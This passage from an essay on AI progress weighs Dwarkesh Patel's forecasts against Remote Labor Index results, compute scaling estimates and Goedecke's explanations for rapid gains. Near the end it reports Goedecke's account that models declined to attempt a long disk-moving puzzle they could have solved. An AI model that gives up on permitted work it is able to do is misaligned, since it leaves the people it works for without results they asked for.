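Patel was less pessimistic in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thought AGI would take another decade or two, and that models would need 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do. By 2030, he expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work. He also thought no company would get far ahead, because competitors quickly copy each breakthrough. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released rival flagship models within days of each other, which fits that prediction. It is too early to judge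 his other predictions, which concern later dates.

Patel also observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) offers a partial test. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

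This is much faster than the pace the pessimists expect. Patel could still reply that a freelance project comes with a brief and a deadline, while an employee has to know how a particular company works. A model could do very well on the index and still be unable to learn a job.

### Why fast progress fits both views

The Remote Labor Index at first seems to refute narrow carry-over. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the share of projects that the best agent failed fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, so about 40% of the failures disappeared. At 3.7 points a year, removing that many would take almost 11 years.

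But that rate applies to a field in which people have already fixed the common failures. Where nobody has fixed any, removing 40% of failures takes only about 170 repairs under the same model, because people fix the most common kinds first. Developers may have paid little attention to freelance work before the index appeared. The jump could therefore come from broad carry-over, a larger AI model, or a few hundred well-chosen repairs. The calculation is rough because a project can fail for several reasons at once, but it shows why a new benchmark can improve very quickly under any of these explanations.

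The gap between Anthropic's models is a little more informative. Fable scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could presumably train both on the same tasks. Fable is one of Anthropic's largest models, which suggests that its training used much more compute. If so, the gap favours the compute view, but Anthropic hasn't said how the training differed.

Evidence from training compute leans the other way. Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. Under the formula from Whitfill and his co-authors, the horizon should double about once a year if training compute stays flat and experimental compute grows fivefold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on research and internal compute. But in early 2026 the horizon was estimated to be growing tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months.

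So the formula explains less than a third of the growth, measured in logarithms. The rest could come from better tasks and environments, the rapid expansion of RL from a tiny base, or the switch to long reasoning, which the models behind the formula's estimates mostly didn't use. Ho's remark therefore counts against tying progress to the size of training runs, and less strongly against tying it to all of a developer's compute. It doesn't show that the rest of the growth came from people writing tasks.

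Some causes of fast progress don't belong to either view. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke takes up Patel's question of why RL hasn't slowed progress, given that longer tasks need more compute per attempt. One possible answer is that developers keep finding mistakes in their training code. Goedecke relays a story that GPT-4's first training run used a number format too imprecise for adding up many small numbers. Fixing an error like that can make the same chips far more productive. An outsider would see only a better model and might credit more compute or better data.

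Goedecke also suggests that models got better at long tasks partly because they stopped giving up. Apple researchers had tested models by asking them to write out every move of a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Goedecke says models failed because they recognized that the solution needed hundreds of moves and didn't try, although they could easily have written a program to solve it. Training on long tasks may have taught later models to keep going. That would count as a repair under the human-refinement view, but it would help with almost every long task, so the progress would look as broad and sudden as progress from more computing power.
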